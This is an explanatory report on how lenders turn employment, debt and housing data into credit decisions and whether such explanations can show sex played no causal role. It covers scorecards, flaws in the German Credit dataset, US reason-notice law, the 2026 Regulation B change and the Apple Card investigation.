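# Explaining credit decisions by employment, debts and housing, and whether this can show that sex played no causal role

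## How does a lender turn employment, debts and housing into a decision?

Lenders use credit scoring to predict whether an applicant will repay a loan. They combine recorded facts about the applicant, called features, into a number, the score, and grant the loan if the score is high enough. Features include how long the applicant has held her job, what other loans she is paying off, and whether she owns her home. In the United States and many other countries, the law requires lenders to tell refused applicants why they were refused. It also forbids lenders to base the decision on certain characteristics, called protected attributes, including sex.

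A woman who is refused credit may therefore receive an explanation that lists her employment, debts and housing but not her sex. The list can be accurate about the points she gained and lost. Whether it also shows that her sex played no causal role in the refusal depends on how the lender arrived at those points and on what "no role" means.

### Learning from past loans

A lender starts with a file of past loans. Each row records one borrower's features at the time of application and whether the borrower later repaid. A learning algorithm searches these rows for the rule that best predicts repayment from the features, and the lender applies that rule to new applicants. Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin (2022) point out in *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* that a lender observes repayment only for people who received a loan. If loan officers used to turn away a certain kind of good borrower,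 the file contains no evidence that those people would have repaid.

The simplest rule is a scorecard, a table that assigns points to each answer on the application and adds them up. To build one, an analyst sorts each feature into a few bands and measures how well each band separates good borrowers, who repaid, from bad ones, who did not. The usual measure is the weight of evidence, the logarithm of the share of good borrowers in the band divided by the share of bad borrowers in it. In a widely used set of 1,000 German bank loans, Raco, in *Mitigating Credit Risk in Banking*, counts 141 of the 700 good borrowers and 93 of the 300 bad ones as unemployed or less than a year in their job. That band has a weight of ln(0.201/0.310), or about −0.43. The band for everyone else has a weight of ln(0.799/0.690), or about +0.15.

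Building a scorecard also involves human judgement. In *Facing the Challenges of Developing Fair Risk Scoring Models*, Szepannek and Lübke (2021) built one on the same loans and dropped the property feature because they saw no plausible business reason why owners of cars, life insurance or real estate appeared riskier.

Logistic regression usually supplies the points. If p is the probability that the applicant repays and x₁, x₂ and so on are her features, the model is

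ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

and the algorithm picks the weights b that make the recorded repayments and defaults as probable as possible. Each feature moves the left-hand side by a fixed amount whatever the other features are, which is why a lender can round the weights and print them as a table of points.

Boosted trees are more complex than a plain scorecard. A decision tree uses a short series of yes-or-no questions to assign each applicant a number. Boosting adds up the numbers from many small trees, fitting each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones. The resulting model can penalise other debts more heavily for tenants than for homeowners, which a plain scorecard cannot do.

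Researchers disagree about how much accuracy more complex models add. Szepannek and Lübke call logistic regression the "gold standard" for scorecards but note that many studies report gains from newer methods. *I think this is fair* (2025), a study of how lay people judge the fairness of a credit model, used logistic regression on the ground that complex models add little accuracy in credit rating.

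A lender turns a score into a decision by setting a threshold. In the notation of Cavus and Yardimci's *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?* (2026), the lender accepts an applicant if the predicted probability of repayment is at least τ, typically 0.5. A lender trying to limit losses would often choose a different threshold. The documentation for those German loans, in the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Statlog (German Credit Data)* (1994), assigns a cost of 5 to treating a bad customer as good and 1 to treating a good customer as bad. Accepting an applicant who repays with probability p then costs 5(1 − p) on average and refusing her costs p, so the two are equal at p = 5/6, or about 0.83. An applicant whose predicted probability of repaying is 0.75 would get the loan at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 5/6, even though her job, debts and housing are the same.

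### Two scorecards and two applicants

This example uses an imaginary lender whose decisions can be checked by hand. The lender records four facts about each applicant as 1 or 0: E = 1 for steady employment, D = 1 for no other debts, H = 1 for owning a home and M = 1 for a man. It has two scorecards to choose from and accepts anyone who scores at least 60 points.

- The blind scorecard, which does not receive sex: 30E + 40D + 30H
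- The sex-using scorecard, which adds points for being a man: 30E + 40D + 15H + 15M

Anna has steady employment, other debts and no home of her own (E = 1, D = 0, H = 0, M = 0). She scores 30 on both scorecards, so the lender refuses her under either one. Bea has steady employment, other debts and a home (E = 1, D = 0, H = 1, M = 0). She scores 60 on the blind scorecard, just enough for approval, but the lender refuses her under the sex-using scorecard, where she scores 45. With only three features besides sex, every possible applicant fits in one table.

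| Steady job | No other debts | Owns home | Blind scorecard | Sex-using, woman | Sex-using, man |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 0, refuse | 0, refuse | 15, refuse |
| yes (Anna) | no | no | 30, refuse | 30, refuse | 45, refuse |
| no | yes | no | 40, refuse | 40, refuse | 55, refuse |
| no | no | yes | 30, refuse | 15, refuse | 30, refuse |
| yes | yes | no | 70, accept | 70, accept | 85, accept |
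| yes (Bea) | no | yes | 60, accept | 45, refuse | 60, accept |
| no | yes | yes | 70, accept | 55, refuse | 70, accept |
| yes | yes | yes | 100, accept | 85, accept | 100, accept |

Under the blind scorecard, an applicant needs any two of the three advantages. The sex-using scorecard applies the same rule to men, but a woman needs both steady employment and freedom from debt, so owning a home never changes her result. Using sex therefore makes no difference to men's results and disadvantages only women like Bea.

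Anna's steady job earns 30 points on both scorecards, and her debts and lack of a home earn none on either. She therefore cannot tell from an accurate list of these points which scorecard the lender used.

### Four things that "sex played no role" can mean

A lender that says sex played no role in Anna's refusal could mean any of the following.

1. Sex was not an input to the model.
2. Changing only the recorded sex would change no output, for this applicant or for anyone.
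3. No other feature was a proxy for sex, meaning a feature that carries information about sex and can stand in for it in a model.
4. Sex had no causal effect on the decision by any route, including through employment, debts and housing.

Three of these four claims closely resemble fairness definitions listed by Szepannek and Lübke. A model satisfies "unawareness" if it is built without the protected attribute. The requirement that two people with otherwise identical features get the same decision whatever their sex is, confusingly, called "causal discrimination". "Counterfactual fairness" is stricter and requires that the decision depend on nothing that sex influences. Szepannek and Lübke regard unawareness as insufficient, and the two scorecards show why some of the four claims can be true while others are false.

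If a model does not take sex as an input, changing an applicant's recorded sex cannot change the model's output, though a loan officer who reads the name "Anna" could still overrule the score. A model that does take sex as an input may give it a weight of zero, in which case changing it also has no effect. The phrase "not an input" is also ambiguous. Hurlin and colleagues describe a method, due to Pope and Sydnor, that includes the protected attribute while fitting the model and drops it before scoring anyone. A lender using this method could truthfully say that it did not use sex to calculate any applicant's score, even though sex helped set the weights.

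The claim about changing the record depends on the words "output" and "anyone". On the scorecard that uses sex, recording Anna as a man raises her score from 30 to 45, but she is still refused, so whether her output changes depends on whether "output" means the score or the decision. "Anyone" matters because the same change raises Bea's score from 45 to 60 and turns her refusal into a loan. A lender could therefore correctly say that Anna would have got the same decision had she been recorded as a man, even though its scorecard awards points for being a man.

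Neither of these claims rules out proxies for sex. The blind scorecard gives 30 points for owning a home, while the scorecard that uses sex gives 15 for owning a home and 15 for being a man. In a town where every man owned a home and no woman did, each applicant would get the same score from both scorecards, so removing sex from the inputs would change nothing. Individually, real features are much weaker proxies. Hassani (2020), in *Societal biases reinforcement through machine learning*, tried to predict gender from 597 loan applications, but the model did poorly on the data as provided. Combinations of features are harder to rule out as proxies, and Hurlin and colleagues warn that non-linear associations between permitted features can reveal group membership.

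The claim about causal effect concerns the applicant's life as well as the model. Suppose that Anna would own a home if she were a man, because employers in her town pay men more. As a man, she would have scored 60 on the blind scorecard and got the loan. Her sex therefore made the difference between a loan and a refusal, even though it was not an input and changing the sex on record would not change the decision for any applicant.

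This claim differs from the claim about proxies in more than strength. Sex may affect employment without employment serving as the lender's substitute for sex, since a steady job also helps people repay. A feature may also correlate with sex among one bank's applicants merely because of who applies there, even if sex has no effect on the feature. Judging the causal claim requires a causal model, a set of equations specifying which variables determine which others, and the scorecard does not contain one.

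### The dataset behind much of the research

Real lenders seldom share their loan files, so researchers testing explanations or fairness methods on credit often reuse the same public data. The German Credit dataset, the 1,000 loans mentioned above, describes each applicant by 20 attributes. Three closely match the imaginary lender's features: time in present employment (five bands, from unemployed to seven years or more), other instalment plans (bank, store or none) and housing (rented, owned or free of charge).

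*Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris and colleagues, 2022) surveyed the datasets used in fairness research and found that 35 of the papers it covered used German Credit. Only COMPAS, a file of criminal defendants, and Adult, an extract from the US census, were more popular. *Representation Fidelity* (2026) cites this count in choosing German Credit for its own audit of credit decisions. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025), a review of software engineering research, counts 37 uses of German Credit.

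The file contains only loans that a bank in southern Germany granted from 1973 to 1975, so it includes nobody in Anna's position. The compilers also oversampled failed loans, which make up 30 per cent of the rows but roughly 5 per cent of the original sources. A model trained on the file will therefore give an average borrower a 0.70 chance of repaying, when the chance based on the bank's own loans would be about 0.95.

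A worse problem is that the dataset has no column for sex, only an attribute called "personal status and sex" that combines sex with marital status. For 25 years the accompanying code table assigned each code to one sex. The statistician Ulrike Grömping showed in 2019 that much of this table was wrong, and the UCI Machine Learning Repository now offers a corrected version, *South German Credit* (2019). According to its documentation, sex "cannot be recovered" from the attribute, because single men and women who are not single share a code.

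| Code | Applicants | Meaning in the old table | Corrected meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | man, divorced or separated | man, divorced or separated |
| 2 | 310 | woman, divorced, separated or married | woman who is not single, or single man |
| 3 | 548 | single man | married or widowed man |
| 4 | 92 | married or widowed man | single woman |

Studies that use the old code table, such as Hurlin and colleagues', count 310 women and 690 men. Under the corrected table, the 310 include both women and men in unknown proportions, and the 690 "men" include all 92 people whose code identifies them as women. The true number of women could be from 92 to 402, leaving aside widows, whom the code table does not clearly place. *credit* (2019), a dataset issued with the data for a statistics textbook, appears to cover the same loans and lists 402 women and 598 men, the totals that result from counting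 everyone with code 2 or code 4 as a woman.

The errors also affect explanations. Szepannek and Lübke had to correct 11 of the 20 attributes, including housing, whose labels were attached to the wrong codes. The two values for foreign workers were swapped, so 96 per cent of the borrowers at a German bank appeared to be foreigners. Fabris and colleagues observe that such errors do not change a model's numerical results, because the algorithm uses only the codes. But an explanation has to tell the reader what the codes mean, so wrong labels make it inaccurate.

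Researchers have been slow to adopt the correction. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) split the attribute into separate columns for sex and marital status two years after the correction. *First-See-Then-Design* (2026) sorts the old categories into male and female, including a "female single" category that has no rows. Cavus and Yardimci compare "Male Single" with "Female / Non-Single" applicants. Their test data contain only 22 refusals in one group and 14 in the other, too few for a reliable comparison even with correct labels.

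Álvarez (2026), in *Implementing Causal Perception*, concedes that the attribute "conflates sex and marital status" but uses it anyway, following an earlier paper's convention. The experiment simulates two credit officers whose causal models differ only in whether sex affects credit risk directly. With a threshold of 0.70, one officer approves 24 per cent of the supposed women and 83 per cent of the supposed men. The other approves 44 and 61 per cent, and the two disagree about 65 of 300 applicants. The finding that one assumption can change so many decisions is sound whatever the attribute records, but the approval rates are not evidence about women.

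Likewise, much of the work on this dataset can show that a method runs, or that two methods disagree when given a column of ones and zeros, but not how a bank treated women or how much sex contributed to a score. Fabris and colleagues call experiments that extract sex from the data "noisy at best", which, given the table above, understates the problem.

Szepannek and Lübke instead deleted the attribute and invented a gender variable based on the status of each borrower's checking account. Of the 700 borrowers in their training data, they labelled the 381 in the two riskier bands (default rates of 45 and 40 per cent) as men and the 319 in the safer bands (21 and 11 per cent) as women. Their scorecard did not use this variable, but it did use the checking account, so its scores still differed between the invented sexes. Because they had built the link themselves, they knew how gender was connected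 to the score, which no one can learn from the bank's own file.

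## What must a refused applicant be told, and how have claims of sex discrimination been tested?

If Anna lives in the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires her lender to give her an explanation. Congress passed the Act in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating on the basis of sex or marital status, and in 1976 it added race, religion, age and several other grounds. Before the Act, lenders typically made a woman find a male co-signer even if she was her family's breadwinner, according to the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021). The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, implements the Act through a set of rules called Regulation B.

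The duty to give reasons is separate from the ban on discrimination, so a lender can give Anna its reasons without proving that it ignored her sex.

### What a reason notice contains

A lender that refuses an applicant must send her a reason notice, which US law calls an adverse action notice. The lender can state its reasons in the notice or tell her that she has 60 days to ask for them. If she asks, it must answer within 30 days. Under the standard quoted in the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), the lender must give specific, principal reasons that "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".

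Lenders can take their wording from the sample forms in the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002*. The first form is a checklist of 23 common reasons, several of which concern employment, debts and housing.

| Subject | Reasons on the sample form | What the imaginary lender scores |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | Temporary or irregular employment; length of employment; unable to verify employment | Steady employment |
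| Debts | Excessive obligations in relation to income; delinquent past or present credit obligations with others | Having no other debts |
| Housing | Length of residence; temporary residence; unable to verify residence | Owning a home |

None of these phrases fits Anna's refusal. She has a steady job. Her lender never asked about her income, so it cannot truthfully write that her debts are excessive in relation to it. Owning a home also has little to do with how long someone has lived there. A lender may not pick the closest phrase if it is inaccurate. In the CFPB's example, a lender that considers only bank references must write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references". Anna's lender would have to use the "other" line and write something like "existing debts" and "home ownership".

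It need not tell her how or why either fact counted against her, so Anna would not learn that owning a home would have earned her 30 points on the blind scorecard but only 15 on the sex-using one. The sample letter for lenders that use credit scoring adds little. It explains that the system gives each item of information a numerical value, based on how past customers repaid, and that the applicant got too few points. It then lists the reasons she did not score well "compared with other applicants". The letter includes any score the lender obtained from a credit reporting agency, but it has no space for her total on the lender's own scorecard or for the pass mark. It also does not identify the other applicants used for comparison, and the choice of those applicants can change the list of reasons.

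Bea has a steady job and a home, so on the scorecard that uses sex she missed points only for having debts and for not being a man. She would have got the loan as a man. Because the notice must be accurate, it would almost certainly have to list her sex, and the lender would then be admitting in writing that it broke the Act. A lender that scores sex therefore has a strong reason to break another part of the Act by leaving sex off the notice. Honest lenders also leave it off, so Bea can learn very little from its absence.

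These notices are better at exposing ordinary mistakes than discrimination, although the CFPB describes them as a tool to prevent and identify discrimination. An applicant who has held the same job for ten years and sees "length of employment" given as the reason for refusal knows that something is wrong and what to dispute.

Complex models make it harder to state the reasons for a refusal accurately. The CFPB warned lenders in a 2022 circular that using a complex algorithm did not excuse them from giving reasons, and it added examples in the 2023 circular. If an algorithm turned someone down because of her profession, a notice that gave the reason as "insufficient projected income" would probably be unlawful, even if the lender believed that the profession mattered only because of the income. This example is relevant to sex discrimination because men or women dominate many occupations. An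 applicant who knows that her occupation counted against her can ask whether the model marks down jobs that women tend to do, which she would have no reason to ask if the notice mentioned only projected income.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*, a list on its website. Lenders must still give specific reasons for a refusal, because the circulars only interpreted existing law. The appendix still bars lenders from simply ticking the closest reason on the form, and the agency's 2026 changes to Regulation B did not change the notice provisions. But lenders no longer have the regulator's view of how specific they must be when a model uses unusual data.

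European data protection law lets people learn more about the method. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025, a mobile phone company had turned down a customer after an automated credit check. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that such a customer can demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a mathematical formula is not enough. It suggested that a company might instead tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If the data included sex, an honest answer could show Bea that a man with her record would have got the loan, while Anna might learn only that a man with hers would also have been turned down.

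### Two kinds of discrimination

US law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected attribute. *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*, by the Attorneys General of Massachusetts and 13 other states, gives the example of a policy that women cannot be police officers. Disparate impact means applying a neutral rule that disadvantages one group more than others without sufficient justification.

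The scorecard that uses sex is a case of disparate treatment, even if the men in the lender's file really had repaid more often. The Act allows a statistically sound scoring system to use age, provided that it does not mark elderly applicants down, but makes no such allowance for sex. The current commentary, printed in the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), reads: "Besides age, no other prohibited basis may be used as a variable."

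Disparate impact came into credit law from employment law. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court allowed workers to challenge neutral employment practices because of their effects. The Federal Reserve Board, which then wrote the credit rules, adopted the idea in 1977 as the "effects test". Under this test, a practice that disproportionately harmed women could be unlawful even if the lender did not intend to discriminate. The lender could defend the practice on the ground that it met a legitimate business need and that no less unequal practice could reasonably meet that need as well.

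Suppose that far fewer women than men own homes in the imaginary lender's area. Women refused under the blind scorecard could have challenged the 30 points for home ownership without having to prove why the lender chose them. The lender would have answered that homeowners repay more reliably. The dispute would then have turned to whether an alternative, such as a scorecard that replaced home ownership with a record of paying rent on time, could predict repayment as well while refusing fewer women.

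The town described earlier, where every man owns a home and no woman does, illustrates the difference between the two kinds of discrimination. Each applicant there gets the same score from the blind scorecard as from the one that uses sex. The lender whose scorecard uses sex would still be guilty of disparate treatment, because sex is one of its criteria. The lender with the blind scorecard would have applied a neutral rule, so unless it chose home ownership in order to keep women out, a claim against it could succeed only under the effects test.

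### The 2026 change to Regulation B

On 22 April 2026 the CFPB published a rule deleting the effects test from Regulation B. The rule took effect on 21 July, as the law firm Cooley notes in *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. The regulation now states that the effects test does not apply under the Act. A neutral criterion is unlawful only if it functions as a proxy for a protected characteristic and the lender designed or applied it intending to help or harm people because of that characteristic.

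The CFPB bases the change on the Act's wording, which forbids discrimination "on the basis of" sex. When the Supreme Court has allowed disparate impact claims under other laws, it has usually relied on phrases about consequences, such as "otherwise adversely affect" in employment law and "otherwise make unavailable" in housing law. The credit Act contains no such phrase. The Federal Reserve Board had relied instead on congressional reports, including a 1976 Senate report that left courts and agencies free to "look at the effects of a creditor's practices". The CFPB argues that such reports cannot supply what the text lacks.

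The CFPB received about 64,500 comments on its proposal, and most opposed it. Opponents could cite a 2015 Supreme Court decision that section 805(a) of the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans, allows disparate impact claims. Like the credit Act, that section has no phrase about consequences. The CFPB replies that the same section exempts appraisers who consider neutral factors, which would be pointless unless neutral factors could lead to liability. It finds no comparable exemption in the credit Act.

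Opponents also pointed to the Act's provision on punitive damages, under which courts consider how far a violation was intentional. They argued that courts would have little to consider if every violation had to be intentional. The CFPB answers that the provision may distinguish degrees of intent, such as purposeful and merely knowing conduct. That reading is possible but not the most natural one.

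Earlier court decisions do not settle whether the credit Act allows disparate impact claims. Two federal appeals courts have accepted such claims, though with little analysis of the Act's text, and the Supreme Court vacated one of those judgments on other grounds. Two other appeals courts assumed, without deciding, that such claims were possible.

Many commenters worried especially about automated credit models, because intent is hard to prove when an algorithm sets the weights. The CFPB answered that the ban on intentional proxies would still protect borrowers, and that disparate impact liability could burden AI developers and hold back models that might expand access to credit. It was also concerned that lenders afraid of disparate impact claims would start considering protected characteristics when designing their policies, which the Act is meant to prevent.

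The answer about proxies is of limited help with machine learning, because an algorithm can create a proxy for sex without anyone intending it, and the lender may not even know. A woman who suspected this would have to show that the lender designed or applied the criteria to disadvantage women. Under the old test, she could have started with evidence of the refusals.

Under the new rule, the CFPB mainly asks whether the lender used sex itself or deliberately used something else in its place. Of the four things that "sex played no role" can mean, a lender therefore most needs to establish the first, that sex was not an input to the model. If so, the second is also true, that changing the recorded sex would change no output. Whether another feature is a proxy for sex matters only if the lender intended to use it as one. Whether sex affected the decision through employment, debts or housing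 does not matter unless the lender used one of those features as a deliberate substitute for sex.

Even the narrower question is not entirely clear. The commentary forbids lenders to use sex "as a variable" without distinguishing between fitting a model and scoring applicants with it. That leaves some doubt about whether lenders may use the method mentioned earlier, which uses sex only for fitting. The commentary also assumes that credit scoring systems generally "treat all applicants objectively", and that the risk of disparate treatment comes from the human discretion around them. This is reasonable for a printed table of points, which anyone can check for sex, but if a model has thousands of inputs, somebody first has to check what they are.

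The CFPB also did not settle what counts as evidence. Lenders asked it to confirm that statistical gaps between groups cannot by themselves prove disparate treatment, and it left that to the courts. They also asked whether they could keep estimating the make-up of their applicant pool to check their own decisions. The agency declined to give guidance, saying the answer would be too detailed for a regulation.

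### Challenges to the rule, and the laws it does not change

The courts may not accept the CFPB's reading. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, considers the outcome unclear, and the agency concedes that courts have the final say on what a statute means. On 29 October 2026, the National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations sued the CFPB in the federal district court in Massachusetts. This was the second suit against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

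*Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from one of the organisations representing the plaintiffs, lists three changes that the plaintiffs want to reverse: the removal of the effects test, a narrower ban on discouraging people from applying for credit, and new limits on loan programmes for disadvantaged groups. Under the new limits, for-profit lenders may no longer use sex to decide who is eligible for such a programme.

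Other federal agencies have moved in the same direction as the CFPB. In August, Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that the Federal Trade Commission had stopped enforcing disparate impact claims. But the CFPB's new rule changes only the regulation under the credit Act. The Fair Housing Act still allows such claims over home loans, and state laws can allow them over other kinds of credit.

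The Attorneys General of Massachusetts and 13 other states, including New York and California, made this point in their guidance of September 2026. They argue that neither the president nor a federal agency can rewrite state law or an Act of Congress. They also defend disparate impact as a way to "smoke out well-disguised intentional discrimination" and to detect prejudice that the decision-maker is unaware of. On this view, the effects test helps determine whether a lender used sex, because unjustified effects can be the only visible sign of a hidden intention.

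New Jersey, which is not among the 14, has adopted its own disparate impact rule, and the Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike it down. Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, reports the association's complaint that the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices, which federal law forbids. The CFPB gives much the same reason for its own change. For now, a nationwide lender could use the blind scorecard without facing the CFPB's old effects test, but it might still have to defend its 30 points for home ownership in a state that tests for effects.

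### The Apple Card investigation

One of the best-known investigations of alleged sex discrimination by a credit model took place while the effects test was still in force. Apple launched its credit card in August 2019, and Goldman Sachs decided who could have one and how much they could borrow. In November a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that the bank had offered him a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although the couple filed joint tax returns and lived in a state where spouses share property. A co-founder of Apple wrote that he too had received far better terms than his wife.

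The entrepreneur was also frustrated that a customer service agent could not explain the difference. The New York State Department of Financial Services points out that federal law requires a lender to explain a refusal but not the size of the limit it grants. Within days the bank reviewed both couples' files and raised the women's limits to match their husbands'. It also dropped a rule that made new customers wait six months before appealing.

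The Department investigated whether the bank had discriminated against women. Its staff read several thousand pages of records, met representatives of both companies and interviewed applicants who had complained. They also obtained the bank's data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants, covering the period from the card's launch to the first complaints, and examined it by regression. The Department did not publish its equation, but a regression for this purpose usually has a form like

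outcome = a + b × (applicant is a woman) + c₁ × (credit score) + c₂ × (income) + …

The outcome could be approval or a credit limit. The analyst estimates the numbers a, b, c₁, c₂ and so on from the data. If b is close to zero, women and men with the same credit score, income and other listed characteristics received similar outcomes on average. If b is clearly negative, women did worse than otherwise similar men.

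The Department concluded that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. It found no policy of giving women lower limits and no sign that the bank intentionally judged them by different standards. It also found that the bank had a programme to keep prohibited characteristics out of its lending policy and statistical model. It reported no evidence of unlawful disparate treatment or disparate impact, but criticised the bank's customer service and lack of transparency.

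These findings reasonably support the claim that sex was not an input, since the Department looked at both the bank's procedures and its results. They also bear on the claim that changing only an applicant's recorded sex would change nothing, although a regression compares groups of similar people rather than running the same person through the model twice. A rule that affects only a few applicants can be missed in an average. Under the scorecard that uses sex, men and women with the same job, debts and housing get different decisions in only two of the table's eight rows. If applicants of each sex were spread evenly across the rows, the lender would approve 50 per cent of men and 25 per cent of women. If only 2 per cent of each sex fell into those two rows, the gap would shrink to two percentage points.

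With so many applicants, a careful analysis would normally detect even a gap that small. But outsiders have to take the Department's conclusion largely on trust, because the Department published no estimate of b, no margin of error and no list of the characteristics it held equal. It also did not explain how large a gap it would have treated as a violation, or how its analysts knew each applicant's sex.

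The regression gives much less support to the claim that no other feature was a proxy for sex. An analyst who compared women who do not own homes with men who do not would find that the blind scorecard gives them exactly the same scores, however many more women it refused for not owning a home. Holding a feature equal removes its contribution to the gap, whether the feature fairly measures risk or stands in for sex.

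For the same reason, the comparison is better suited to finding disparate treatment than disparate impact. The effects test concerns whether a lender is justified in relying on a neutral characteristic that disadvantages women. Comparing women and men who are equal in that characteristic assumes that the lender is justified. The Department may have examined this separately, but it published neither the overall approval rates for women and men nor any comparison with a model with less unequal results.

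The Department also asked the bank to explain its decisions about the people who had complained. In every case the bank could name the factors responsible, such as credit score, debts, income or missed payments, and none was an unlawful basis for a decision. These explanations show that the bank could give lawful reasons, but they cannot by themselves rule out an unlawful one, for the same reason that Bea's notice cannot. The Department's conclusion is stronger because it also rests on records and data.

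Many of the couples complained because they believed that spouses who share their finances are entitled to the same credit terms, but lenders assess each person's own credit history. The Department found that the spouses typically had different credit scores, and that in some couples only one spouse was named on the mortgage or had several credit cards.

This explains how a model that does not use sex could treat a husband and wife so differently, but not why their credit histories differed. If couples more often put the mortgage in the husband's name because he is the man, his sex contributes to his better credit history and so to his higher limit. The Department did not claim to have ruled out such effects. It acknowledged that income, assets and credit history often reflect a long history of gender discrimination, and that a lender who considers only these factors can still pass on its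 effects.

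## How is a refusal divided among employment, debts and housing, and what does a zero for sex mean?

The bank behind the Apple Card could name the factors that led to each decision customers complained about. To do that, or to fill in a reason notice, a lender has to work out how much each feature raised or lowered the applicant's score. The number of points an explanation assigns to a feature is that feature's attribution. Even when a scorecard gives men extra points, an explanation can assign zero points to a woman's sex, so an applicant who sees a zero, or no entry for sex at all, may be wrong to conclude that her sex did not count.

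### Points below the maximum

One common method, "points below maximum", compares the applicant with a perfect one. *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Credit Risk Model Interpretability*, a paper from the credit bureau Equifax by McBurnett, Turner and colleagues, describes it as an industry standard. With a logistic regression, the analyst subtracts the applicant's value for each feature from the best possible value and multiplies the difference by the feature's weight. The lender ranks the results and reports the top four or five.

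A perfect applicant on the blind scorecard has a steady job, no other debts and a home, and scores 100. Anna scores 30. Of the 70 points she loses, 40 are for her debts, 30 are for not owning a home and none are for her job. Her notice would list debts first and housing second.

The calculation is easy and needs no data about other people. But Anna needed 60 points, not 100. The method also ignores how common each shortcoming is, so debts would still come first on her list even if almost everyone the lender accepted had debts too.

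The scorecard that uses sex also has a maximum of 100, but only a man can reach it. Measured against that maximum, Anna loses 40 points for debts, 15 for housing and 15 for being a woman. A lender could instead measure her against 85, the best score a woman can get, and the 15 points for sex would disappear from her list although the scorecard had not changed.

### Shapley values

Other methods compare the applicant with a comparison group of real applicants. Suppose that 80 per cent of the imaginary lender's applicants have steady jobs, 60 per cent have no other debts and 50 per cent own homes. Their average score on the blind scorecard is 30 × 0.8 + 40 × 0.6 + 30 × 0.5 = 63, so Anna is 33 points below average. On a plain scorecard, the analyst can split this gap among employment, debts and housing by multiplying each weight by the difference between Anna's value and the group's average.

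| Feature | Anna | Group average | Weight | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady job | 1 | 0.8 | 30 | +6 |
| No other debts | 0 | 0.6 | 40 | −24 |
| Owns a home | 0 | 0.5 | 30 | −15 |
| Total | | | | −33 |

Anna's job counts in her favour because a fifth of the group do not have a steady one.

This shortcut fails for boosted trees and other models in which the effect of one feature depends on another. If a model penalises debts only for tenants, for example, debts have no single weight. Analysts often use the Shapley value instead. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 to share a team's winnings among its players, and analysts treat the features as the players.

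The analyst begins as if nothing were known about the applicant, so the expected score is the group's average, and then reveals her features one at a time. For Anna, the expected score starts at 63, rises to 69 with her job, falls to 45 with her debts and ends at 30 with her housing. A feature's Shapley value is the change it causes, averaged over all the orders in which the analyst could reveal the features. With n features, the value of feature i is

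φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the expected score when the analyst knows only those features. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. Anna's three features have six possible orders, but on a plain scorecard each feature changes the score by the same amount in every order, so the averages match the table.

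Shapley proved that no other rule satisfies all of these axioms:

- The attributions add up to the whole gap.
- Two features with the same effect on v get the same attribution.
- A feature that never changes v gets zero.
- If a model is the sum of two others, each feature's attribution is the sum of its attributions in those two.

The axiom about zero says that a feature with no effect on v must get zero, but a feature that gets zero may still have effects that cancel out. Besides the model, v depends on the comparison group and on how the analyst fills in the features that are still hidden, and both can change the attribution for sex.

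Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, adapted the method to credit refusals. They compare the refused applicant with a single accepted profile instead of a group average. If f is the score, d₁ and d₂ are the refused applicant's two features and a₁ and a₂ are the accepted profile's, then the attribution of the first feature is

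½ { [f(d₁, d₂) − f(a₁, d₂)] + [f(d₁, a₂) − f(a₁, a₂)] }

This is the effect of changing the first feature, averaged over the two possible values of the second. If a penalty applies only when both features are unfavourable, each feature gets half of it.

### Who should Anna be compared with?

US rules give lenders some choice in how they select the reasons for a refusal. The CFPB's official commentary on reason notices, *Comment for 1002.9*, gives two examples of acceptable methods. A lender may pick the features on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of people at or slightly above the pass mark, or furthest below the average of all applicants. It may also use any other method that gives substantially similar results.

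These two methods give Anna different reasons. Compared with all applicants, her debts count most against her, at −24, followed by housing, at −15. But everyone who scores exactly 60 on the blind scorecard is like Bea, with a steady job, other debts and a home. Compared with them, Anna gets −30 for housing and 0 for debts, because they have debts too. Her notice would then give housing as the only reason, and she would not learn that paying off her other loans would also have raised her score to 70, enough to get the credit.

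The division also depends on what the lender means by "slightly". If 70 counts as slightly above 60, and the three kinds of applicant who score 60 or 70 are equally common, then two thirds of the comparison group have each advantage. Debts again contribute most, at about −27, compared with −20 for housing.

Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, measured how often such choices matter. They simulated credit records, trained a boosted-tree model on them and refused the riskiest 20 per cent. In each of five runs, they explained 400 refusals by comparing each refused applicant with 50 people who had narrowly passed. They chose the 50 either at random or by similarity to the applicant, measured by how often the model's trees grouped the two records together. Switching from random to similar people changed the leading reason for 32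 per cent of applicants. Replacing the model's scores with the true risks, known from the simulation, changed it for only about 7 per cent.

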